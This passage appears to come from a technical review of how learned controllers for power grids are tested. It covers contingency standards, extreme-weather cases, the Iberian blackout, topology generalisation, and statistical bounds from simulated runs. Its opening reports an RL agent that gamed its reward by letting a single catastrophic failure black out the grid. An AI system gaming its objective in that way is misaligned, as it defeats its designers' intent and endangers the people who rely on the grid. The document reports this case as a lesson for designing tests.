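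When Peter and Korkali rewarded the agent mainly for avoiding cascading failures, it often let a single catastrophic failure black out the grid before a cascade could develop. This agent would have scored well on a test whose pass criteria counted only cascades.

Neither Peter and Korkali nor Manoharan simulated faults, stuck breakers or failed protection. Their tests are closest to the steady-state parts of P1 and the extreme events, so they provide little evidence of how a trained policy would perform in P3 to P6.

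### The European rules

The European Commission's regulation sorts contingencies by cause instead of listing detailed fault scenarios. An ordinary contingency is the loss of a single element. An exceptional contingency is the loss of several elements with a common cause, such as two circuits on one tower. The loss of several elements without a common cause is "out of range". Operators list the ordinary contingencies and use an agreed method to select which exceptional ones to include.

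These rules apply during operation, so operators analyse the grid as a policy has left it. This makes the European check closer to a controller test than a planning study of future years is. However, the regulation exempts operators from N-1 during switching sequences and while they prepare and activate remedial actions. A topology policy that switches equipment every few minutes could spend much of the day within that exemption. A test should therefore record how long the grid goes without N-1 security, as well as whether it regains it.

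### A standard for networks, used on a controller

TPL-001-5.1 is a standard for testing planned networks, not controllers, so a pass may show only that the network has enough spare capacity to tolerate a poor policy.

The objection is partly right, but the standard already requires planners to simulate automatic controls that affect the area they study. Its examples include tap-changing transformers and switched capacitors in steady-state studies, and generator excitation controls and power flow controllers in stability studies. If a learned policy operated such devices, a realistic study would need to include it. Running each episode again without the policy also shows how much of a pass is due to the network. (Whether a regulator would accept the policy is a separate matter.)

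A conventional voltage regulator responds to a few measurements according to known equations. A learned policy may respond to every measurement on the grid, and retraining can change all of its responses at once. The standard lets planners reuse a study for up to five years if the system has not changed materially. Every retraining of a learned policy should count as a material change and require a new run of the whole suite.

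The standard also requires planners to simulate the "expected" operation of automatic controls. P4 and P5 cover breaker and protection failures, but no category covers a controller that receives bad data or stops working.

### Failures the list leaves out

A test suite for learned policies should also include wrong and delayed measurements, lost communication and failure of the policy itself. *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* (2026) shows one way to test with poor measurements. It evaluates a trained policy, without further training, under greater uncertainty about the loads than in training, on a simulated grid with 59 lines, storage and 10 controllable generators. It also tests whether a filter that estimates the true loads can limit the loss of performance. Repeating each run with exact load data would show how much of the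 loss comes from poor information.

The feeder controller with k = 5 shows why such tests must include changing conditions. With d = 0.06, a constant one-step delay does no harm if the voltage had already been 0.06 pu above nominal. The deviations are the same as without the delay, except that each of the later ones lasts two steps. Lost communication is more serious because, if the controller replaces the missing reading with zero, the inverter stops and the deviation returns to 0.06 pu, above the limit of 0.05.

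Keeping the last reading works better at first. The feeder settles at a deviation of 0.0467 pu, with the inverter absorbing 0.133 pu of reactive power, and holding that reading keeps the feeder there. This fallback would therefore pass a test that ended before sunset. But if d falls to −0.06 after sunset, the inverter continues to absorb reactive power and the deviation reaches −0.073 pu, which is worse than with no inverter.

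Engineers should also combine these failures with the listed events, because the same cause can produce both. A substation that loses its power supply may stop sending measurements just as its protection fails. After an ordinary line outage, a delayed reading may show the line as still in service, and the policy would then choose its first action based on the grid's state before the outage.

Testers can add the policy to the contingency list as one more element that can fail. On a grid with 1,000 elements, this adds one single loss and 1,000 pairs, which is a small addition to the 499,500 pairs already there. In a test modelled on P3, the policy stops, operators or conventional controls take over, and then a line trips. The interval between the policy stopping and the line tripping must allow for the time people need to notice that the policy has stopped. In some episodes, the policy should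 also stop partway through a switching sequence, leaving the grid in a topology that was meant to be temporary.

A policy that keeps running but sends wrong commands can do more damage than one that stops. For a topology policy with a limited set of actions, an engineer can simulate every permitted action from each starting condition, whether or not the policy would choose it. If an action causes a cascade, the system that carries out the commands needs to block it, because further training can't prevent a software fault from sending that command.

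## Extreme weather and unfamiliar grid layouts

A contingency test usually removes equipment from a grid whose operating conditions resemble the training data. A heatwave or a new network layout changes those conditions. The policy may then receive combinations of measurements that were absent from its training data, and the model used to derive a certificate may no longer describe the grid.

### The standard for extreme heat and cold

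A separate NERC standard, TPL-008-1 (*Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements for Extreme Temperature Events*), requires North American planners to assess their networks under one extreme heat event and one extreme cold event at least once every five calendar years. All the planning coordinators in a zone choose these events together, so neighbouring companies study the same weather.

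According to FERC, NERC compiled a library of events from 43 years of weather records. Planners may also develop their own from at least 40 years of data. An event qualifies if it is among the 20 most extreme in the zone, ranked by the three-day average of daily maximum or minimum temperature. If those 20 are separate events, weather at least as severe as the mildest of them occurs about every two years. An event can therefore qualify as extreme without being rare, so events from the top of the ranking are better for testing a policy.

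For each event, planners build a benchmark case with load, generation, transmission and power transfers adjusted to the temperature. They also build a sensitivity case that changes at least one of generation, load or transfers. They then simulate three of the categories from TPL-001-5.1 for equipment at 200,000 volts and above.

| Category | Event | Load shedding in the benchmark case | If the benchmark case fails | If the sensitivity case fails |
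|---|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | None | No, except as an interim measure | Corrective plan | Evaluate possible actions |
| P1 | Loss of one element | Yes, after considering alternatives | Corrective plan | Evaluate possible actions |
| P7 | Loss of two circuits on the same towers, or both poles of a direct-current line | Yes | Evaluate possible actions | Evaluate possible actions |

"Evaluate possible actions" applies where the study finds instability, cascading or uncontrolled separation.

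FERC approved the standard in February 2025, but most of it is not yet in force. The first requirement, which only assigns responsibilities, took effect on April 1, 2026. The rules on choosing events and building cases take effect in April 2028, and those on simulations and corrective plans in April 2030 (Kang, 2025, *Reliability Standard TPL-008-1*). ERCOT, the Texas grid operator where Kang works, plans to finish its first study by December 2029. The standard covers 62 planning coordinators and 204 transmission planners in the United States, so within a few years most regions will have a weather case that a policy's developer could reuse.

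That case needs changes before it can test a policy. Planners study selected moments, but a policy should run through the whole event because its decisions on the first hot day affect the grid on the third. The standard also leaves out P3, in which two losses occur in succession. Planners instead include generator outages from the start, so the policy never has to respond to them. Kang also stresses that the standard covers system-wide problems, not local voltage collapse. A policy could therefore let voltage collapse in one city without causing a failure under the standard.

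### Building a case in which everything moves together

Suppose a region uses 1,000 MW. It has 200 MW of wind power and 450 MW of gas generation, and it imports the remaining 350 MW over lines that can safely carry 500 MW. The table gives invented but plausible figures for how a heatwave might change this.

| Change | Imports needed | Import limit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 350 MW | 500 MW | 150 MW |
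| Demand rises by 120 MW | 470 MW | 500 MW | 30 MW |
| Wind power falls by 100 MW | 450 MW | 500 MW | 50 MW |
| A 90 MW gas unit fails | 440 MW | 500 MW | 60 MW |
| Line ratings fall by 10% | 350 MW | 450 MW | 100 MW |
| All four | 660 MW | 450 MW | −210 MW |

An engineer who varies one quantity at a time sees four passes. The combination needs 210 MW more than the lines can carry.

Random sampling also misses this case if it draws each quantity separately. If the four changes are independent and each occurs in 2 percent of hours, they all coincide in 0.02⁴ of hours, or about one hour every 700 years. But hot, still air causes all of them. If the demand peak occurs in 2 percent of hours, and each of the other three changes then has a 50 percent chance of occurring independently, all four coincide in 0.02 × 0.5³ of hours, or about 22 hours a year. A policy trained on independent samples would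 almost never have encountered such hours in training.

A realistic case keeps the weather intact:

1. Take temperature, wind and sunlight from the same hours of a real event, at every location on the grid.
2. Convert them into demand, wind and solar output, power station capacity and line ratings.
3. Draw equipment failures with probabilities that depend on the weather, so that one cold night can disable several gas plants.
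4. Apply the same weather to neighbouring regions and reduce the imports they can offer.
5. Run the closed loop from a few days before the event until a few days after it, and add P1, P3 and P7 events in the worst hours.

Step 4 matters because a policy may have learned to rely on power from neighbouring grids. In ordinary training data, at least one neighbouring grid nearly always has spare power.

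A certificate over a box of independent ranges covers every combination of values within those ranges. However, most certificates for grid models assume fixed line ratings and a fixed topology, and extreme weather changes both.

### The Iberian blackout as a test case

On April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power completely. The weather was mild and sunny, so no temperature standard would have flagged the day. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, describes the event in *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) as the first of its kind, because generators disconnected one after another while voltage was rising.

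Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarises the panel's final report. After oscillations at 12:03 and 12:19, operators cut exports and reconnected lines. This damped the oscillations but raised the voltage, because lightly loaded lines produce reactive power. From 12:32:00 voltages climbed further as large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW. These plants ran at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stayed in proportion to their active power whatever the voltage. If a plant absorbs 20 Mvar of reactive power for every 100 MW of active power it generates, a 500 MW drop in output removes 100 Mvar of absorption when the grid needs more.

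At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped on high voltage, disconnecting 355 MW of generation. Plants near Badajoz disconnected another 727 MW at 12:33:16, and a further 928 MW was lost in the next two seconds. Each loss reduced the absorption of reactive power and raised the voltage at the plants still connected. By 12:33:24 the last link to France had disconnected.

Grid2Op's survival tests would not have exposed a voltage controller to this sequence, because they reward a policy for managing line overloads. A P1 study comes closer, since it includes the loss of a transformer. But P1 starts with a short circuit, which pulls voltage down, while the Granada transformer tripped as voltage rose. Planners would also normally assume that generators stay connected for as long as the rules require. The panel found plants whose protection acted at lower voltages than the rules allow, or without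 the time delay that would have let a brief spike pass. A simulation that uses the prescribed settings might therefore never reproduce the start of the cascade.

The most suitable test is a failure search that can vary how fast plants change their output, run on a model with the real protection settings. The search should score scenarios by how close they come to each relay's trip setting. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the 400 kV grid near Granada was at 417.9 kV (1.045 pu) when the transformer tripped, which is within even the stricter European limit of 420 kV. The relay responded to voltage on the transformer's 220 kV side, so a search that scored scenarios by the margin on the main grid would have rated this moment as safe.

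A test can also miss a violation by requiring it to last too long. *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL* (gruizlegal, 2026) reproduces a section of the final report which states that voltage in Spain was above 1.1 pu for 16 seconds. The European incident scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so a test that used this threshold would have recorded no overvoltage in Spain before the blackout.

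The table lists test requirements based on the panel's findings. Several come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the results.

| What happened | What the test needs |
|---|---|
| Operators disconnected shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, when voltage was low during the oscillations | A start before noon, so that the policy's own decisions determine which reactors are connected at 12:32 |
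| About 58% of reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, and staff could not switch in the rest in time | Realistic delays between a command and its effect |
| Renewable plants changed output quickly at a fixed power factor | Fast ramps in which reactive power follows active power |
| Several large conventional plants met their reactive power target less than 75% of the time | Generators that deliver less than the policy asks for |
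| Rooftop solar systems tripped without operators being able to see it | Losses that do not appear in the policy's measurements |
| Load shedding worked as designed and did not stop the collapse | The existing emergency schemes, running alongside the policy |

Engineers designed the existing load-shedding schemes for falling frequency, but disconnecting customers usually raises voltage. In the event in the last row, a policy trained only on frequency emergencies might have shed load early and made the overvoltage worse.

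A policy that acts every five minutes could have made at most one decision in the 84 seconds between the start of the final voltage rise and the loss of the last link, so it could have helped only by keeping more reactive power in reserve beforehand. The panel's simulations suggest that larger reactive power margins could have prevented the cascade, whereas much higher inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe. Bialek (2026) adds that only ten conventional plants were providing dynamic voltage support, few of them in the south. Because a policy can use only the reserves available, a fair test would compare it with the best achievable response as well as with what operators did.

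Nobody can replay the day exactly. The panel could not establish why some of the smaller wind and solar units disconnected. Together with others that ramped down, these units accounted for 208 MW. The panel also recommended that operators agree on a way to save a common grid model straight after a major event. An engineer should therefore simulate many versions of the event with different assumptions about the missing data, and check that the collapse occurs without the policy before testing the policy. The event should also stay out of the training data, because a policy trained on it may learn to handle that blackout and little else.

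### What counts as an unfamiliar layout

Weather changes the measurements a policy receives, while a change in topology alters how those measurements relate to one another. Researchers often report that an agent "generalises" when they haven't changed the topology, so what the claim means depends on which conditions they kept out of training.

| Test | Kept out of training | Use that a good result would support |
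|---|---|---|
| New line outages | Layouts with certain lines out of service | Operation during outages nobody trained for |
| New substation configurations | Certain ways of splitting a substation | Operation alongside other switching, such as maintenance |
| New equipment | A line, generator or battery | Keeping the policy when the network grows |
| A different grid | The whole network | Training on one grid and operating another |

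An ordinary fully connected neural network takes a fixed number of measurements as input. Adding a generator adds measurements, so the network cannot run without changes. A graph neural network applies the same weights at every point of the grid, so it can run on a layout of any size, but this does not guarantee good decisions.

The choice of held-out cases also affects the result. If two identical circuits run side by side, losing one has almost the same effect as losing the other, so training on the first outage and holding out the second barely tests how the policy handles an unfamiliar layout. A topology policy also creates new substation configurations itself during training, so the engineer has to record every one it visits to know which are still unfamiliar.

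### Results for topology agents

The clearest evidence on line outages not seen in training comes from de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2025), in *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control*. They trained neural networks on the 14-bus grid to imitate an expert program that simulates the available actions and picks the best. The training data covered the full grid and the loss of any one of six lines, and the test used the loss of two other lines.

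Researchers compared a fully connected network with two graph networks. The simpler graph links equipment at a substation only if it shares a busbar. A node therefore receives no information about the other busbar, to which the policy might move the equipment. The richer graph includes both busbars.

The table gives the share of decisions that matched the expert's and the share of simulated days completed without a blackout. In the blackout test, an opponent disconnected one of the two new lines for four hours, twice a day. The final column shows results with a safeguard, in which the agent first simulates its chosen action and does nothing if the action would push line loadings above their limits.

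| Agent | Matches, familiar layouts | Matches, new outages | Days completed, new outages | Days completed with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 76.6% | 34.7% | 83.7% | 87.9% |
| Simpler graph network | 73.0% | 61.1% | 86.1% | 89.3% |
| Richer graph network | 78.5% | 65.1% | 88.0% | 91.5% |
| Richer graph network trained on the new outages | – | 80.7% | 92.7% | 95.0% |
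| No action | – | – | 54.2% | – |

The fully connected network lost more than half of its accuracy on the new outages but still completed most days. De Jong and colleagues explain that several actions are often acceptable, so choosing differently from the expert doesn't necessarily cause a blackout. It may also have helped that the lines were out for only eight hours a day.

The new outages were easier than the familiar ones. With no action, the grid survived 54.2 percent of days with new outages and 46.6 percent with familiar ones. The richer graph network's similar completion rates, 88.0 percent with new outages and 87.8 percent with familiar ones, are therefore not evidence of perfect generalisation. The proper comparison is with the network trained on the new outages, which failed on 7.3 percent of those days. The richer graph network failed on 12.0 percent, about 1.6 times as many, and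 the fully connected network on 16.3 percent.

The safeguard helped every agent but did not eliminate the gap. It adds little time, raising the richer graph network's average decision time from about 4 to 16 milliseconds. It depends on the simulator having the correct layout, so it protects against a policy that misjudges a new topology but not against an operator's outdated grid model.

The study covers single-line outages on eight of the grid's 20 lines. De Jong and colleagues chose the six training outages because the expert program could handle them well. They did not hold out any substation configurations, though their results suggest that unfamiliar ones would be harder. On familiar layouts, the richer graph network matched the expert in 95.3 percent of cases when no substation was split and in 64.1 percent when one was.

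Larger grids may suffer less from any one outage. *Transferable Graph Learning for Transmission Congestion Management via Busbar Splitting* (2025) trained graph networks on an intact grid and tested them after line outages. Performance dropped on the 14-bus grid, but the drop shrank as the grids got bigger, because one line matters less in a large network. This is reassuring about the average outage, but an average over hundreds of outages can hide the few lines whose loss rearranges the flows, which are the ones operators worry about.

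Zetto and colleagues trained an AlphaZero-style agent, which combines a neural network with a tree search that simulates sequences of actions, to control a 14-bus grid. Its survival score was 98.43 percent, compared with 91.8 percent for an agent trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and 10.5 percent for taking no action. They held out 10 percent of the load and generation series, so the test shows that the agent copes with new days on the same grid. They did not test unfamiliar layouts, where search might help as long as the simulator has the right layout. Cutting the list of permitted actions from 203 to 82 made the agent worse, probably because it removed unusual configurations that a strained grid sometimes needs. A list pruned for one layout could therefore be a poor fit for another.

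In *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, Dogoulis and Cordy (2026) used a graph network to predict the overload that would remain after each action. Their policy then chooses from a shortlist of the safest actions. They tested it on three grids, with five unseen week-long episodes for each.

| Grid | PPO | Dogoulis and Cordy | Strongest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
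| 14-bus | 83% | 100% | 100%, by simulating every action |
| 36 substations, with maintenance | 69% | 88% | – |
| 118-bus, with maintenance and an opponent | 6% | 22% | 36%, by an agent built for this grid |

The percentages are the average share of the week that each controller survived. On the largest grid, where the opponent could cut up to three lines at once, the new policy lasted about 36 hours and the specialised agent about 60 hours. Neither is close to what an operator needs. The perfect score on the 14-bus grid is also weak evidence, because with no failures in only five runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45 percent (at 95 percent confidence).

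Dogoulis and Cordy's method generalises across grids, as they claim, in the sense that the same training procedure worked on all three, but they trained a separate policy for each. They split training and testing by episode and do not report holding any line outages out of training. The specialised agent can't be used on another grid until someone generates a new action list, which takes a great deal of computation. None of these three studies tested a trained policy on a different grid or with equipment added after training.

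### The feeder after an outage

The proof for the feeder controller with k = 5 assumes X = 0.1. Suppose an upstream line trips and power reaches the feeder by a longer route, which raises X to 0.25. For simplicity, d stays at 0.06.

If the inverter starts from zero, the controller measures a deviation of 0.06 pu and absorbs 5 × 0.04 = 0.2 pu of reactive power. The deviation falls to 0.06 − 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.01 pu. This is inside the band where the inverter does nothing, so it stops absorbing and the deviation returns to 0.06 pu. The deviation keeps alternating between 0.01 and 0.06 pu for as long as d stays the same, and the voltage breaks the limit at every second step.

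Each correction is now too strong. A change in the measured deviation comes back multiplied by −kX, which was −0.5 before the outage and is −1.25 after it. A power flow study would not reveal the problem, because the equations still have a steady solution, even though the closed loop never settles there. The deviation at that solution is 0.038 pu, which is comfortably within the limit and smaller than the 0.047 pu before the outage.

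The controller meets the limit only when kX = 0.5, which requires k = 5 for X = 0.1 and k = 2 for X = 0.25, so no single gain suits both layouts. Switching the gain when the line trips also fails, as the table shows, even if an engineer has proved that the controller meets the limit for each pair of k and X. The table starts with the inverter settled at −0.133 pu before the outage.

| Step after the outage | Deviation, k stays at 5 | Deviation, k changes to 2 |
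|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0267 | 0.0267 |
| 1 | 0.0517 | 0.0567 |
| 2 | 0.0204 | 0.0417 |
| 3 | 0.0595 | 0.0492 |
| 4 | 0.0107 | 0.0454 |

With the new gain, the voltage settles after one violation. The proof for k = 2 assumed that the inverter starts from zero, but the outage left it in a different state. Separate certificates for two topologies therefore do not cover the change from one to the other. The starting set for the second topology has to include every state the grid can be in when it leaves the first.

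A larger system needs such a proof for each layout in which the policy may act, and for each change between layouts. The 14-bus grid has 20 layouts with one line out, not counting those with split substations, and switching policies are already hard to verify for other reasons. The alternative is to treat X as another uncertain quantity and prove the limit for its whole range. For the feeder, this would immediately produce a counterexample.

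### Recognising conditions outside the tested range

An engineer can limit the claims about a controller to conditions that the proofs or tests already cover, rather than extend the proofs. A monitor checks whether current conditions are within that range and hands control to a simpler method if they are not. The claims then apply only while the monitor reports that conditions are in range.

Topology is the easiest condition to check, because breakers report whether they are open or closed. The monitor compares the layout with a list of tested layouts. It can also compare the grid's response with the expected one, in case a breaker report is wrong or late. On the feeder, the outage first shows up as a drop in the deviation from 0.0467 to 0.0267 pu, which a cloud over the solar panels could also cause. The monitor can tell the two apart after the inverter's next action, which changes reactive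 power by 0.1 pu and moves the deviation by 0.025 pu, so X must be 0.25 if d has not changed. However, that action also raises the deviation to 0.0517 pu, which breaks the limit.

Loads and weather need more than a range for each quantity. In the heatwave example, every change on its own might have occurred in training. A monitor has to judge the combination. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how quantities normally move together. For two loads, measured as a and b standard deviations from their averages and with correlation ρ, it is

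D = √[(a² − 2ρab + b²)/(1 − ρ²)].

Suppose the loads of two neighbouring towns have a correlation of 0.8. If both loads are two standard deviations above average, as on an ordinary hot day, their Mahalanobis distance from the average, D, is 2.1. If one is two standard deviations above average and the other is two below, D is 6.3. A test that only checked each load against its own range would accept both cases.

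Distance from the training data is only a rough guide to danger, because a policy may work well far outside that data or fail well inside it. The monitor's inputs also matter, since a check on main-grid voltage would have missed the first major trip of the Iberian blackout. The panel recommends indicators that detect weakened grid states and the risk of rapid voltage changes, and a monitor for a voltage policy could use the same ones.

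Any handover needs its own test, because the simpler method starts from the state the policy leaves. Holding the feeder inverter's last setting already fails after sunset on the original layout, and it does worse after the outage, when the deviation reaches −0.093 pu. A strict monitor also triggers handovers most often in storms and heatwaves, when several things change at once and operators have the least time to take over.

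## From simulated runs to a claim about the real grid

A monitor can restrict a policy to conditions that engineers have tested, but those tests are usually a limited number of simulated runs. *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an early study on a 14-bus system, argued that a policy which performs well on many unseen episodes deserves more trust and can go into online use. Whether good test results justify this conclusion depends on the number of episodes, how the engineer chose them, and how closely the simulator matches the grid.

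### The zero-failure bound

Suppose each run fails with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n successes, an engineer can reject any p that would have made this result less than 5 percent likely. The largest p that remains solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so with 95 percent confidence

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For more than about 30 runs this is close to 3/n.

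| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 24 | 11.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% |

*PowRL* (2022) describes a topology agent that survived all ten scenarios of a competition test set that had no opponent. Even if those ten had been a random sample, the agent could still fail in a quarter of such scenarios. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 runs would take about 30,000 successes in a row.

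The meaning of such a figure depends on the length of a run. One failure in 10,000 runs is one every 192 years if each run lasts a week, but one every 35 days if each run is a single five-minute decision. Short runs also miss slow failures. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) caps each episode at 200 steps, which is under 17 hours at Grid2Op's usual five minutes per step, so its tests cannot reveal a failure on the second day.

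### Runs that are not independent

A policy that survives all 8,064 steps of a 28-day run has passed one test, not 8,064, because load and wind change little from hour to hour and each action affects the state in which the policy makes its next decision.

Splitting a long scenario into days only partly solves this. De Jong and colleagues cut 1,000 scenarios of 28 days into 28,000 one-day episodes and reset the topology between days. A cold week still makes seven episodes difficult at once. If each scenario supplies m episodes whose outcomes have correlation ρ, then n episodes carry about as much information as

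n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, the 28,000 episodes count as about 7,600. With ρ = 1 they count as 1,000, and the bound for a policy that never failed would rise from 0.011 to 0.30 percent.

Overlapping runs further overstate the sample size. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* made 90 training environments from 18 week-long series by starting three-day runs on five different days of each. That gives 270 simulated days, but only 126 distinct ones. This is a sensible way to add variety to training, but a test built this way would count many hours two or three times.

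Separate series from one data generator can be statistically independent and still all omit the same conditions. If the generator never produces a windless week, 30,000 runs will not contain one.

Competition scenarios are also chosen rather than sampled at random. According to *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge*, the organisers chose 24 hidden test weeks, two from each month, to represent the range of problems that operators face. *PowRL* reports that the second-placed agent, binbinchen, completed 13 of these weeks but none of the 24 in a similar set supplied to entrants. If the supplied set had been a random sample, the agent's success rate would be below 11.7 percent, and it should have completed fewer than three of the hidden weeks. Chance can't plausibly explain the difference. *PowRL* suggests overfitting as a cause, and the selection of scenarios may also have contributed.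 A pass rate on chosen weeks doesn't measure how often a policy would fail in a year.

### Averages that hide blackouts

The competition gave −100 points for an immediate blackout, 0 for lasting as long as an agent that does nothing, 80 for completing the week, and up to 20 more for saving energy. Over 24 weeks, an agent averages 50 points before any energy bonus if it completes 20 weeks and blacks out immediately in the other four, or if it completes 15 and lasts only as long as the do-nothing agent in the other nine. In *PowRL*'s results for the supplied scenarios, the agent that completed the most weeks, 12, scored 54.0, while one that completed 10 scored 61.1.

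*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives an example with a cost budget of 25 per episode. Over 100 episodes, a policy has no cost in 90 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, which is within budget, but its average cost over the worst tenth of episodes, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR), is 100. Tetteh and Fleming measured CVaR for five standard safe reinforcement learning algorithms on simulated robot navigation tasks. One algorithm had a mean cost of 19 and a CVaR of 139, and CVaR exceeded the budget for every combination of algorithm and task.

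The worst tenth of runs is still too broad a group for measuring blackout risk. If one run in 1,000 has a loss of 1,000 and the rest have none, the average loss over the worst tenth (the CVaR) is only 10.

Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expectation*, use an exponential measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes. For a total reward R and a negative number β, it is

(1/β) ln E[e^(βR)],

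where E denotes the average over runs. In the same example R is −1,000 in one run and 0 in the others, so the ordinary average is −1. The exponential measure is −314 with β = −0.01 but only −1.7 with β = −0.001, so its sensitivity to a blackout depends heavily on this choice. A tester should report the number of failed runs and the worst violation alongside any summary score. If the sample contains no blackout, none of these measures will reveal the risk of one.

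### Sampling rare failures

Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the test than on the real grid. To correct for this, the engineer weights each result by the condition's real probability divided by its probability in the test.

Suppose a severe cold snap occurs in one week in 1,000. An engineer simulates 500 weeks with a cold snap and 500 without, so the weights are

0.001/0.5 = 0.002 for a cold week, and 0.999/0.5 = 1.998 for an ordinary one.

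If 50 cold weeks and no ordinary weeks end in a blackout, the estimated failure probability is

(50 × 0.002 + 0 × 1.998)/1,000 = 0.0001.

A thousand randomly chosen weeks would probably have contained no failure. But the true failure rate could be well above the estimate of one in 10,000. Five hundred ordinary weeks without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.6 percent in such weeks, which would add 60 times as much to the total as the cold snaps do. A single blackout in an ordinary week would have raised the estimate to 21 in 10,000. The method saves computing only if the engineer already knows, from physics or from a failure search, where the failures are. The estimate also depends directly on the assumed frequency of cold snaps.

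Subset simulation needs less advance knowledge because it approaches the failure in stages. An engineer might start with 1,000 random runs and keep the 100 with the highest line loadings. Small random changes to the loads and outages in those runs produce 900 more that are at least as severe, with an acceptance rule that preserves the scenarios' relative probabilities. The engineer then keeps the worst 100 of these 1,000 and repeats the process. If a tenth of the runs at each of four stages pass that stage's threshold, and the last threshold is a blackout, the failure probability is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. This takes 3,700 runs, in which plain sampling would find 0.37 failures on average. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely path to failure and does not estimate the total probability of failure.

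The stages help only if severe runs resemble failing ones. A topology policy can switch from a good action to a disastrous one after a tiny change in loading, and a run with moderate loadings may be closer to that switch than a run with high ones. Multilevel splitting, a related method, copies a run partway through and continues each copy with different disturbances. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes that importance sampling and splitting cause many failures by design, which may be dangerous if the failures are severe. This doesn't matter in a simulator, but it rules out both methods on a live grid.

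### Conformal bounds

Conformal methods use earlier runs to compute a limit for the next one. An engineer runs the policy n times, records the highest line loading in each run, and sorts the results. If the next run comes from the same source, its highest loading is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. That loading therefore stays at or below the k-th smallest recorded value with probability at least k/(n + 1). With 99 recorded runs, it stays at or below the 95th smallest value with probability at least 95 percent.

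This requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, only that the old and new runs are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally probable. Retraining the policy, adding a line to the grid, or entering a season missing from the earlier runs breaks this condition. Consecutive hours of one run are not exchangeable either, so the example uses a single number per run.

The probability is also an average over all the samples the engineer might have drawn. The next run has a 4 percent chance of exceeding the highest loading in 24 runs. This is lower than the zero-failure bound of 11.7 percent, but that bound holds for at least 95 percent of possible samples, whereas an unlucky conformal sample can give a limit that later runs exceed much more than 4 percent of the time. Conformal methods still need large samples, since a limit that the next run has at most a 1 in 10,000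 chance of exceeding requires at least 9,999 earlier runs.

### What a steady-state simulator leaves out

All of these statistics describe the simulated grid. According to its documentation, Grid2Op focuses on decisions a person could make, roughly minute by minute, and does not aim to simulate fast automatic controls. The documentation lists protection against voltage violations as a future addition. Users can connect a dynamic solver, but most published topology tests use steady-state power flow. The documentation also describes Grid2Op as a research testbed that nobody has tested in production, and van der Sar and colleagues list the gap between its test cases and real grids as a significant open challenge.

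Each omission can turn a failure on the real grid into a pass in the simulator.

| Omission | Simulated result | Possible result on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Voltage settles at 0.97 pu after an outage | A relay reacts to the dip before voltage settles and disconnects a wind farm |
| Inverter dynamics | The power flow equations have a solution within limits | Inverter controls oscillate and never settle there |
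| Voltage collapse | The solver finds no solution, and the tester discards the run | Voltage falls until customers lose supply |
| Delays | The action takes effect at the next step | The command arrives after the line has tripped |
| Operator action | Only the policy switches equipment | An operator changes the same substation, and the two actions together overload a line |

De Jong and colleagues left out three scenarios in which the power flow solver failed to converge, and state that the agents had not caused this. Three in 1,000 equals the 0.30 percent bound on the failure rate that 1,000 successes would support. A solver can fail for numerical reasons or because the grid cannot deliver the power customers demand, so a tester should count every such run as a failure until the cause is known.

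A steady-state simulator also jumps from one topology to the next without modeling the transition. Han and colleagues treat this transition as a separate problem and describe research on topology control during disturbances as still at an early stage.

The network model may leave out the breakers inside substations. In *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021) explain that planning studies usually represent a substation as a single point, whereas control rooms use models with every breaker. They describe a European disturbance in which a busbar coupler opened and split a substation in two. The flows shifted, several lines overloaded, and the grid separated into two islands within 20 seconds. The system studies had neglected this contingency because their model did not include the coupler's breaker. A topology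 policy splits substations on purpose, so it needs to be tested on a model that includes the breakers.

### Comparing the simulator with recordings

Engineers can check a simulator by replaying a real disturbance. They set the model to the grid's state just before the event, apply the recorded faults and switching, and compare the simulated voltages, power flows and frequency with the measurements. They should keep some events out of tuning for this check, because an engineer can match almost any single recording by adjusting enough parameters.

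A simulation's starting state is an estimate. Cassiadoro and colleagues note that state estimators balance their equations by adding small fictitious loads around the network, which can add up to a significant error. They also cite the 2011 outage in Arizona and Southern California, after which investigators found that differences between planning and real-time models could produce conflicting results. A policy that passes on one of these models may fail on the other, so it should be tested on both.

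Recordings show how the grid behaved under its existing controls. A new policy may move the grid into states that no recording covers, and a simulator's good match with past events is only weak evidence that it is accurate in those states.

Electromagnetic-transient simulation can fill part of this gap. It calculates voltage and current waveforms and models fast inverter controls, while simpler models track only the waveforms' magnitude and phase. *Resilient Control of Networked Microgrids using Vertical Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested three learned policies this way. The policies adjust the voltage settings of inverters in three connected microgrids on a 123-bus feeder to counteract an attacker who alters those settings. The researchers trained the policies on a simpler model with seven attack scenarios, then moved them to a simulator with 50-microsecond steps.

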